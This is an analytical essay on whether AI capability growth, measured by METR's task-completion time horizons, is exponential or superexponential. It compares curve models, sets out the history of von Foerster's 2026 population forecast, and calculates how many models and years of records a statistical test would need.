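# Missing long-run data for testing claims of superexponential AI progress

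## The claim and the records used to test it

AI systems have improved quickly since 2019, but forecasters disagree about how that improvement will continue. Some expect AI abilities to keep doubling at a steady rate, as the density of components on computer chips did for decades under Moore's law. Others expect superexponential growth, in which the rate itself rises and each doubling takes less time than the last. The two groups can agree about nearly all of the same few years of data and still make forecasts for the automation of computer programming that differ by decades. Testing which group is right requires a long record of AI ability on a single scale. Few such records exist, and the best known starts with a model from 2019.

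### Doubling time and the logarithmic plot

Suppose the best AI system can complete programming tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and this length doubles every six months. It reaches two hours after six months, four after a year, eight after eighteen months and sixteen after two years. The doubling time is six months, and growth with a constant doubling time is exponential. The five points rise more and more steeply on an ordinary graph, which many people take for acceleration. A logarithmic plot gives equal space to equal multiples, so the distance from one hour to two is the same as from eight to sixteen. The five points lie on a straight line on such a plot, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

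If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, the doublings take 6 months, then 5.4, 4.9 and 4.4, and the system reaches sixteen hours after 20.6 months instead of 24. On the logarithmic plot, the points curve upward so slightly that an error of a few months in the dates would hide the curve. The difference grows over time, and ten doublings take 39 months instead of 60. By month 60, the system with the constant doubling time handles tasks of 1,024 hours, while the other, if nothing interrupted the trend, would have passed every finite length. Superexponential growth that would reach infinity at a finite date, as in this example, is called hyperbolic growth.

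A trend can also speed up once and then hold its new pace. On the logarithmic plot, this looks like two straight lines joined at a bend. A single speed-up is good evidence that progress has accelerated, but it is not by itself a reason to expect another.

### From single benchmarks to task lengths

Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their models, have produced plenty of scores, but those scores do not form a continuous series that could show a long-run trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how models usually learn to score very well on a new test soon after it appears, and researchers then replace it with a harder one whose scores cannot be compared with the old ones. Someone who looked at speech recognition scores in 2013 might have projected them to 2015, but could not have predicted from them that reading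 comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

A test is saturated when models solve so much of it that it no longer separates them, and each generation of tests saturates sooner than the last. This is partly because test developers often deliberately choose questions that current models fail, as Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Scores on such a test start near the bottom of the scale and cannot exceed 100%, so the curve has to flatten however fast the models improve. The curve's shape also depends heavily on the spread of difficulty among the questions, so it is a poor guide to whether progress is exponential or faster.

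Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoided the problem by rating tasks of very different difficulty on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to do them. They assembled about 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are single software steps that take a person one to thirty seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Most of the others take between a minute and thirty hours, and seven are research engineering problems with a fixed rating of eight hours. A typical task from the middle of the range, converting data between formats by working out the rules from examples, takes about 56 minutes. Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 timed attempts. The researchers had to estimate the times for 21 tasks themselves.

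They then ran each AI model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time people take to do the task, h is a length of time estimated for the model, and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and maps zero to one half. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model should succeed half the time, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The same curve also gives an 80% horizon, which is four to six times shorter.

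The name is easy to misread. As one of the paper's main authors explained in a note on METR's site nine months later, a two-hour horizon refers to the amount of human labour in the task, not how long the model can work by itself. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would. It also fails half of the tasks at that length, so someone can't safely hand over every task shorter than two hours.

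The earliest model on the chart, GPT-2 from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds. OpenAI's o3, from early 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, which is between eleven and twelve doublings in six years. The twelve frontier models (the most capable of their time) lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days. The doubling time for the 80% horizon was almost the same, at 204 days. In a New York Times article that The Indian Express reprinted, Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said that her team had not expected "such a clear trend and such a straight line".

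The o3 model's time horizon was above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and METR's researchers wrote that progress in 2024 and early 2025 may have been faster. They put little confidence in a trend for those years alone, because it included only seven frontier models. They also converted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software repairs, into time horizons. Those scores covered little more than a year and gave a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The researchers suspected that part of the gap came from how the benchmark's annotators had estimated human times.

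The record has grown since. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis from October, uses 228 tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

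### Where the superexponential claim came from

The claim appeared almost as soon as METR announced its result in March 2025, in the comments under METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* on the discussion forum LessWrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, called the graph probably the most important single piece of evidence on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. He expected future progress to curve away from a straight line, with each doubling taking perhaps 10% less time than the last. His rough calculations with his colleague Eli Lifland then pointed to AGI in 2028.

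His argument relied little on the data points. He said that an AI that could reliably do anything a professional can do in ten years would hardly need four more doublings, and two more years, before it could do tasks that take 160 years. At some point it would match people on tasks of any length, and the measured horizon would shoot upward. Thomas Kwa, the METR paper's first author, replied that he basically agreed, but that such a forecast was too speculative for an academic paper. He said nobody could choose the curve without relying on prior beliefs: "does it speed up by 10% per doubling or 20%?"

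The forecasts behind AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid AI development, quantified the idea a few weeks later. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicted when the first superhuman coder would arrive, meaning a system that can do all the coding of an AI company's best engineer, only much faster and cheaper. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic gave 50%, 40% and 10% for the same three cases. In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, as in Kokotajlo's comment.

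The forecasters cited one piece of evidence from the record, that horizons had doubled about every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with every seven months over the whole period. They added that this rested on few data points. Even with many more points, comparing two rates could show only that the pace had changed, since a single speed-up in 2024 would produce the same two rates. In December 2025 the forecasters added a disclaimer that their work relied heavily on intuitive judgement, because "there simply isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively".

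The choice of curve matters a great deal to the date. Lifland's central values were an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, a doubling time of 4.5 months, and a requirement of ten years on METR's scale for a superhuman coder. If ten years means 20,000 working hours, the distance is a little over sixteen doublings. At a constant pace these take about 73 months and end in the spring of 2031. With each doubling 10% shorter they take about 37 months and end in the spring of 2028. (This leaves out the forecast's other adjustments, such as the time needed to make the system cheap.)

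The AI Futures Project later built a more elaborate model, in which the spread is even wider. The note on METR's site singles out the parameter that sets how superexponential the growth of time horizons will be, and says "we have little data" on it. Changing this parameter moves the model's date for the first "Automated Coder", an AI that can take over a company's coding, anywhere between 2028 and 2050. Ordinary measurement error seems to matter much less. METR estimated in its announcement that if every horizon on the chart were wrong by a factor of ten, the dates forecast by the straight line would shift by only about two years.

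The dispute sharpened in November 2026, after METR had spent several weeks inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR found progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. A doubled pace is by itself a single speed-up, but the alarming forecasts also assume that the speed-up will feed on itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, states this assumption as a condition, writing that "If acceleration compounds", a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, made their forecasts earlier in response to METR's findings. All of them now expect that an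 AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

### Combined indices and records of inputs

Task lengths are one of three kinds of record that bear on the question. Another combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Models that have taken both an old test and its harder successor link the two scales. Such an index estimates a test's difficulty from the models' results, whereas METR estimates it from how long people take to do the tasks. The index can therefore cover subjects in which nobody has timed people, and a saturated test can drop out without ending the series. However, its scores are in points, which have no plain meaning as hours do. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which also includes models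 it has not released.

The remaining kind of record tracks the inputs to AI systems, above all training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It reaches back further than the time-horizon series and doesn't depend on having a test hard enough to challenge the newest model. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found in 2018 that the computing power used in AI training had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found that compute had begun to grow faster around 2010, at the start of the deep learning era. The METR paper cites both. But compute measures effort, and the ability gained from a given amount of it depends on algorithmic efficiency, which improves from year to year. A straight line for compute is therefore compatible with a curved one for ability. In that case, something other than compute growth would have to explain the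 curve, perhaps better algorithms or AI systems that do part of the research.

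## Superexponential growth, a single speed-up and an S-curve told apart

Forecasters use "superexponential" for several different curves. Some reach infinity on a fixed date and others never do, and a single speed-up in exponential growth can look like any of them for years. The differences are easiest to see when each curve is written as a formula.

### The formulas

Let H be the time horizon, t the time in years, and log the base-2 logarithm. H doubles each time log H increases by 1, so the slope of log H against t is the number of doublings per year.

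For exponential growth with slope b, the doubling time is 1/b:

log H = a + bt

A single speed-up needs two slopes and a date s for the bend:

log H = a + b₁t, until date s

log H = a + b₁s + b₂(t − s), after date s, with b₂ larger than b₁

The simplest superexponential curve is the quadratic, which adds a squared term:

log H = a + bt + ct², with c above 0

Its slope is b + 2ct, which rises by the same amount every year, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. But the doubling time never reaches zero, and there is no date at which the horizon becomes infinite.

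Hyperbolic growth does have an end date, T:

H = C(T − t)^−q

As t approaches T, the bracket shrinks towards zero and H grows without limit.

For the shrinking doublings in Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, let d be the fraction of the last doubling's time that the next one takes. With d at their 0.9 and an invented first doubling of 4 months, the whole infinite series adds up to a finite time:

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

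The first n doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. A system that starts at one hour reaches about a million hours, or 500 working years, in month 35. The infinitely many remaining doublings all fit into the next five months.

This is hyperbolic growth in another notation. In the example, each doubling takes a tenth of the time left before month 40. Under the hyperbolic formula, each doubling also takes a fixed share of the time left before T. The two formulas match when q = 1/log₂(1/d), so q is about 6.6 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (d = 0.9), and 1 if each takes half as long (d = 0.5).

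The end date is very sensitive to d. If each doubling took 20% less time than the one before, instead of 10%, the end date would move from month 40 to month 20. But the third doubling would finish only about a month earlier, after 9.8 months instead of 10.8. A forecaster with three doublings on record would need very accurate dates to tell the two cases apart.

An S-curve has a ceiling, L. The usual version is the logistic curve:

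H = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here k sets the initial growth rate, and m is the date on which H reaches half the ceiling. On a linear plot, H rises fastest at m, the curve's inflection point. On a logarithmic plot, the curve never steepens. It starts almost straight and gradually flattens, and by m its slope has fallen to half its starting value. When H is at 1% of the ceiling, the slope is still 99% of its starting value, so nobody can work out the ceiling from early data.

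### A single speed-up that looks superexponential

Suppose a time horizon doubles every 7 months for two years and then every 4 months for two years. (These numbers are invented too.) An analyst who measures it once a year and doesn't know about the change after two years might fit a quadratic curve to the five points. The table compares that curve with the real path, in doublings since the start, and then extends both.

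| Year | Single speed-up | Best-fitting quadratic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 1.57 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 3.43 | 3.65 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 6.43 | 6.28 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 9.43 | 9.47 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 15.43 | 17.49 | 2.06 |
| 8 | 21.43 | 27.71 | 6.28 |

Within the four years of data, the quadratic is never off by more than about 0.22 doublings, or roughly a sixth of the horizon. Real measurements are much less precise. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says the error bars on a single model's horizon have usually been about a factor of two, or one doubling, in each direction.

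The two curves separate quickly after that. The quadratic overstates the horizon by a factor of four by year 6 and almost eighty by year 8. Its doubling time falls from about 3.5 months at the end of the data to 2.1 months by year 8, when the real doubling time is still 4 months.

The usual statistical methods for choosing between curves may not help here. Many penalise each adjustable number, to keep complicated formulas from being chosen just because they are flexible. The quadratic has three adjustable numbers, while the single speed-up has four, including the date of the bend. With noisy data, such a method could easily select the quadratic even if progress actually sped up only once.

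### S-curves, alone and in combination

The opposite mistake is to conclude too early that progress is levelling off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's time horizons support an S-curve about as well as an exponential, though they grant that the data alone cannot rule out either. They treat AI ability as the product of separate technologies, each with its own S-curve. In their account, basic language models improved exponentially until further scaling became too expensive. Training models to reason step by step, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, then kept the overall trend going. They expect growth to level off if no new breakthrough follows.

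They prove a theorem about the simplest version of this idea, a product of S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints. The product grows exponentially before the first midpoint, its growth slows at each midpoint, and it levels off after the last. It can't be superexponential at any stage, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and every S-curve bends downward on a logarithmic plot.

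The formula they fitted to METR's data works a little differently:

ability = base × (1 + reasoning)

(This omits two scaling constants.) The reasoning term is zero for models without that training, so the bracket starts at 1, climbs as the technology improves, and settles at a higher level. As it begins to climb, the trend on a logarithmic plot can steepen. A new technology could therefore make the trend truly curve upward until the technology matures.

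*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that exponential growth always ends but objects to assuming that it is ending now. The airspeed record flattened at about 3,500 km/h, but only after three or four generations of engine had each replaced the last. Energy forecasters predicted year after year that solar power's growth was about to level off, and it didn't. The next AI model released after Ge and colleagues' analysis also departed from their curve.

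The essay recommends Lindy's law for someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend. Under this law, a process will last, on average, about as long again as it has already lasted. The essay dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old and gives it a 22% chance of changing within two years (1 − 7/9). But the law measures a trend's age from its last change, and progress may have sped up in 2024. If it did, the present trend is only about two years old, and the same calculation gives a 50% chance of another change within two years. The law doesn't predict the direction of that change, which could as easily be a second speed-up as a slowdown.

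### The same progress in different units

All of these curves describe H, the horizon in hours, and using a different measure of progress can change their shape. For example, an index of AI ability might rise by 10 points a year. If every 5 points correspond to one doubling of task length, the horizon grows exponentially. If later doublings need fewer points than earlier ones, the horizon grows superexponentially, although the index still rises by 10 points a year. Even hyperbolic growth can appear as a straight line: when q is 1, 1/H falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero on the end date.

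Anyone claiming superexponential growth therefore has to state the unit. Even when tasks are measured in hours, each doubling in length need not add the same amount of difficulty. Two Berkeley statisticians tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They used the record of which AI systems solved each of METR's tasks to estimate how hard it was for AI, then compared that difficulty with the time people needed.

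Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is thus much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart gives both steps the same height. Even if a developer's models improved at a steady rate, the chart would show their horizons growing quickly through this range and then slowing down.

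The statisticians also plotted the ability scores without converting them to hours. After rescaling, the scores almost matched the horizons from a METR-style analysis, more closely than the statisticians' own corrected horizons did. The statisticians suggest that the standard method may have been measuring a general ability score by accident. If so, METR's straight trend line reflects a steadily rising score at least as much as exponentially growing task lengths. The statisticians do not dispute the exponential trend.

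One argument Lifland and Jurkovic gave for superexponential growth is that, for people, the gap in difficulty between one-month and two-month tasks seems smaller than the gap between one-day and two-day tasks. If this holds for AI systems too, horizons measured in hours will grow superexponentially even if research continues at the same pace. An upward curve on METR's chart would then not be evidence that AI was speeding up its own development.

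### Horizons measured against people

The professionals who attempted METR's tasks also failed some of them, and they failed more often as the tasks got longer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on LessWrong, proposes using their success rate as the bar instead of a fixed 50%. It uses METR's success curve for people as well as models, in a slightly different notation where x is the length of the task in minutes:

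p(success) = σ(α + β × log x)

The number α sets the general level of success, and β sets the steepness as before, though here it is negative. The human-relative horizon is the length at which the model's curve crosses the human one. The model is more reliable than the people on all shorter tasks:

log horizon = (α_human − α) / (β − β_human)

For METR's human baselines, α is 2.55 and β is −0.39. For OpenAI's GPT-5, α is 4.1 and β is −0.58. The two curves cross at about 4.5 hours. GPT-5's ordinary 50% horizon is 2.3 hours, and the professionals' 50% horizon, calculated the same way, is 98 minutes.

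Measured this way, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. The post's author then compared exponential and hyperbolic curves using Akaike weights, which divide a total of 1 between the curves according to fit, with a penalty for extra parameters. The hyperbolic curve received 0.99 for the human-relative horizon. For METR's 50% horizon, the exponential curve received 0.55, close to an even split, and the author acknowledges that METR's own measure looks exponential. The comparison left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the author warned that the results were quite sensitive to such choices.

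Much of this result comes from the definition. The denominator is the gap between the model's slope and the human slope, so the horizon becomes infinite when that gap closes, even if nothing sudden happens to the model. In an invented series of models, α stays at 4.1 while β improves in equal steps from −0.58 to −0.49 to −0.40. The 50% horizon grows from 2.2 hours to 5.5 and then 20. The human-relative horizon grows from just under 5 hours to about 770 hours, and then to a 47-digit number of minutes.

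Something similar soon happened with a real model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its β was −0.40, almost the same as the human slope, and its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of 440 minutes. The author told readers not to read much into the exact figure.

The main objection is that the human baselines are weak. METR had played down its human success rates because participants had little incentive to finish long tasks. It adds that they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. The fitted human success rate on 16-hour tasks is 22%. If better-motivated professionals would reach 50%, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 falls from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.4 minutes.

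The author accepts the objection and calls for better baselines, but replies that the projected date on which models overtake people at every task length moves only from September 2026 to the end of December. This is weaker support than it seems, because both dates assume the hyperbolic curve. When the author instead extended the noisy trend in β, the projected date was around 2029.

### World population and 13 November 2026

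The best-known hyperbolic forecast concerned the number of people on Earth. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published it in *Science* in 1960. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve, where t is the calendar year:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is very close to 1, so each doubling takes about half as long as the last. The formula reaches infinity 87% of the way through 2026, and the paper's title gives the date as Friday, 13 November.

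The fit was very good, with a typical error of about 7% over nearly two thousand years. The authors explained the growth by arguing that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can master its surroundings better and grow faster. The predicted end date also seemed to settle as evidence accumulated. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and they put their own margin at five and a half years.

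That margin was probably too narrow even for a forecaster who trusted the formula. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page where readers can adjust the curve, points out that an end date around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well by eye.

The forecast did well for about thirty years. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) notes that in the 1970s and 1980s it was closer than many demographers' projections. In 1987, Umpleby described world population in *Science* as "Still Ahead of Schedule". IBTimes UK says that population began to fall behind the curve around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says it was still ahead at the halfway point in 1994. The difference is small because the two lines crossed at a shallow angle. The table compares the years in which population reached each new billion, by United Nations estimates,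 with values calculated from the 1960 formula.

| Year | World population (billions) | 1960 formula (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.8 |
| 2011 | 7 | 12 |
| 2022 | 8 | 45 |

The formula's failure was visible much earlier in the growth rate than in the total population. Hyperbolic growth needs a rate that keeps rising, but UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) cites the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that the rate peaked in the early 1960s. United Nations figures put the peak at 2.2% in 1964, only four years after the paper appeared. The formula required just 1.6% that year, so the population was growing faster than forecast, and it rose above the forecast and stayed there until the 1990s. Anyone who checked only the totals had no reason to doubt the formula until then, about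 thirty years after the growth rate peaked.

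## What records a test would need, and how many observations

Forecasters of AI have data on a few dozen models from seven years, whereas von Foerster and his co-authors could follow one quantity over nearly two thousand years. In those seven years, the tasks, the testing software and the models available for testing have all changed. Any of these changes can bend a trend line even if the pace of research stays the same. To test for superexponential growth, forecasters need a record that lets them rule out these causes and contains enough models to distinguish a slight curve from scatter.

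### A scale that stays the same

A test needs a scale of difficulty that is fixed before anyone sees the results. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and it revised 53 others. On the old tasks, the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes, and GPT-5, from August 2025, had one of 138 minutes. On the new tasks, they had horizons of 3.5 and 214 minutes. The gap between them grew from 4.7 doublings to 5.9, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

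METR considers the new task collection an improvement, but thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Such a rule would let researchers add tasks later with less risk of altering the trend.

The tasks also have to range from easy enough for the weakest models to hard enough for the strongest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much the better model. At the other extreme, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both score nearly perfectly on the older test WinoGrande. Poor measurements at the two ends of a record do the most damage, because a curve departs furthest from a straight line there. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of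 Frontier AI Models*, warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Adding longer tasks reduces the uncertainty. When METR raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper error bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

If the scale is in hours, researchers also need to time people on the tasks, especially the longest ones. METR had done this for only five of those 31 long tasks. Random errors in the times hardly affect the trend, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. Consistently overestimating or underestimating the times for long tasks is more serious, because it shifts the estimates for the newest models but not the older ones. METR credits its researcher Tom Cunningham with pointing out that such an error could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

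### Old models under present conditions

A model's score depends partly on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. METR chooses a scaffold for each new model after trials on a small set of tasks. If scaffolds improve and the old scores stay as they were, the trend credits the models with gains that came from the software. The effect can go either way. When METR changed its testing software but kept the same tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. (Only the drops in score for o3 and GPT-4o were statistically significant.)

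The remedy is to rerun old models whenever the conditions change. METR reran 14 of 33 models for its January revision. Some of the others were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend, some needed major changes to the scaffold, and some were no longer public. METR's trend since 2019 therefore combines old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new values for later models.

Outside researchers are losing access to older models. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, by the end of November 2026 the company had retired every Claude model from before October 2025 on the platforms it runs itself. OpenAI shut down the first GPT-4 in March 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, and scheduled GPT-5 and o3 to follow on 11 December. METR published old and new values side by side for seven models. The last of the seven to be retired, Claude Opus 4.5, is due for retirement on 22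 January 2027, and after that outside researchers won't be able to repeat the comparison through the companies' standard services.

The same problem affects other fields. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, examined 8,931 uses of named models in biomedical papers. In 42% of those uses, the developer had retired the model by publication or was due to retire it within two years. They add that developers may update a model that is still on sale without announcing it, so the same name may refer to different systems.

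Retirement also prevents researchers from finding out whether an old score was right. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) audited its own earlier results and found that ten of the fifteen hosted models it had named disappeared in two waves in June and July 2026. Some models had originally seemed to fail, but the records could not show whether the model, the provider or the testing software was at fault, and by then nobody could run those models again.

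Researchers could regain access to retired models. Anthropic acknowledges that they lose access for comparative studies, but it has committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and hopes to make past models available again at some point. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after shutting it down. Regularly re-running old models for research would require an agreement with the companies, but no new technology.

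### Training dates, unreleased models and inputs

METR plots each model at its release date, which comes some time after training ends. A change in that delay can look like a change in the pace of progress. Suppose the time horizon of a developer's models doubles every four months, measured by the date training ends. For a year the company releases each model six months after training, and over the next year it steadily cuts the delay to two months. The second year's releases then cover 16 months of development, so the horizon doubles four times that year instead of three. On a chart of release dates, the doubling time falls from four months to three, even though it is still four months when measured by the date training ends.

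The record should include unreleased models for a similar reason. If companies start holding back their best systems, public progress slows while development continues, and a later release can make up the difference in one jump. METR's chart covers only public models, and METR warns readers that the chart is not a complete record of the most capable ones because METR's capacity is limited. In May 2026 it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. The company data that METR examined in November are a rare exception.

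Even a perfect record of ability would not explain a rise in the growth rate. The forecasters who expect superexponential growth mostly expect AI systems to speed up their own development, but a burst of hiring or spending could produce the same curve for a few years. To separate these causes, researchers need records of inputs from the same companies over the same period. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose several that would serve:

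- the number and seniority of AI researchers
- the division of computing power among research activities
- the share of research spending that goes on computing
- the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance

Much of the work on headcount is gathering existing data, and companies could calculate the spending share from their own accounts. They would still have to build systems to classify how they use their computing power.

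Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would be less useful for this test because they wouldn't show whether the developer whose models improved fastest had also increased its spending.

### How many models reveal a curve

If a record met all these conditions, textbook curve-fitting theory would give the number of models it needs. The figures here are new calculations from that theory, not published results.

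The scatter, σ, is the typical distance in doublings between a model's measured horizon and the true trend. METR's error bars usually extend one doubling in each direction, which is about two standard deviations, so σ is about 0.5.

The curve to detect is the quadratic, log H = a + bt + ct², where c is zero if growth is exponential. An estimate of c will miss the true value by a typical amount called its standard error. With n models, this is σ divided by the square root of n times the variance of t². If the models are evenly spaced over T years, and t runs from the middle of the period, that variance is T⁴/180. Since √180 is about 13.4:

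standard error of c = 13.4σ / (√n × T²)

Suppose the doubling time falls from four months to three over two years, a speed-up that would matter a great deal to forecasts. The slope rises from 3 doublings a year to 4. Because the slope is b + 2ct, it rises by 4c over two years, so c is 0.25. With fourteen models, the standard error of c is 13.4 × 0.5 / (3.74 × 4), or about 0.45, which is nearly twice as large as c itself. The best straight line through this curve misses it by a sixth of a doubling at each end and a twelfth in the middle, while a single measurement is typically off by half a doubling.

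A common test detects a curve when the estimated curvature is more than about two standard errors from zero. If the trend is straight, this test gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The table shows the chance that it detects the curve in the example.

| Length of record | Models | Standard error of c | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 14 | 0.45 | 9% |
| 3 years | 21 | 0.16 | 34% |
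| 4 years | 28 | 0.08 | 88% |
| 2 years | 350 | 0.09 | 80% |
| 4 years | 22 | 0.09 | 80% |

Nobody has 350 suitable models from a two-year period. Even Ho and colleagues, who combined 38 benchmarks, had 179 models in all. Better measurement that halved the scatter would cut the requirement to about 88 models. Waiting for a longer record would help most. The standard error falls with the square of the record's length but only with the square root of the number of models, so doubling the length reduces the error as much as testing sixteen times as many models.

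The four-year figures assume that the same curvature persists, which would bring the doubling time down to 2.4 months by the end of the fourth year. If the growth rate levelled off after two years, the four-year record would have a different shape. Many commercial models also stay on sale for less than four years, including Claude Opus 4, which lasted 13 months.

Even exact measurements would leave some uncertainty, because discoveries come at irregular times. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical paper that makes no forecasts, treats progress as improvements that arrive at random. It sets up a test to distinguish a constant arrival rate from one that keeps rising by a fixed ratio.

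This randomness could make a speedup hard to detect. If each improvement is a whole doubling and takes on average 10% less time than the last, a rough calculation shows that a test needs about twenty doublings for an 80% chance of detecting the speedup, even if every date is exact. The record from GPT-2 to o3 covers fewer than twelve. If each doubling instead consists of ten smaller improvements, the irregularities partly average out, and nine or ten doublings are enough.

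### A bend is easier to see than to tell from a curve

Detecting a single speed-up on a known date takes much less data. Suppose progress jumps from 2 doublings a year to 4, with seven models in the year before the change and seven in the year after. The standard error is about 0.65 for each year's slope and about 0.93 for the difference between the slopes. The true difference of 2 is then about 2.2 standard errors from zero, so the test has a somewhat better than even chance of detecting it. If the slope had instead risen smoothly from 2 to 4 over the same two years, c would be 0.5, only 1.1 standard errors from zero.

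A fitted bend in the middle of the record absorbs fifteen sixteenths of a curve's squared departure from a straight line. An analyst therefore needs sixteen times as many models to show that a trend curves even after allowing for one bend. In the example, a two-year record would need about 5,600 models instead of 350, and a four-year record about 350 instead of 22. The superexponential claim needs this harder test because a single speed-up could explain a positive result from the easier one, which doesn't allow for a bend.

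### Errors that more models do not remove

These figures treat every model as an independent measurement with its own random error. But every model in METR's record attempts the same tasks. In a note on its statistical methods, METR (2026) counts about 80 families of similar tasks, with one to twenty tasks in each.

An error that affects every model equally doesn't affect the test, since it moves the whole line up or down without changing its shape. METR says this makes error bars a bit smaller for comparisons between models than for single models, so a scatter of 0.5 may be slightly pessimistic. But the same tasks tend to test models of similar ability most severely. If one family of these tasks is unusually easy for AI, all the models of one period will look too good. Testing more models on the same tasks won't average this error away, so a record with hundreds of models would also need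 many more tasks.

Models from one developer also tend to err in the same direction. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their general ability predicted, and several did worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern. If the lead passed from Google to Anthropic, a test made up mostly of programming could show a speed-up that a broader test would not. Related models also provide less information than the same number of independent models. If fourteen models come in seven pairs, and half the variance of the error is common to both members of a pair, they provide only about as much information as nine independent models.

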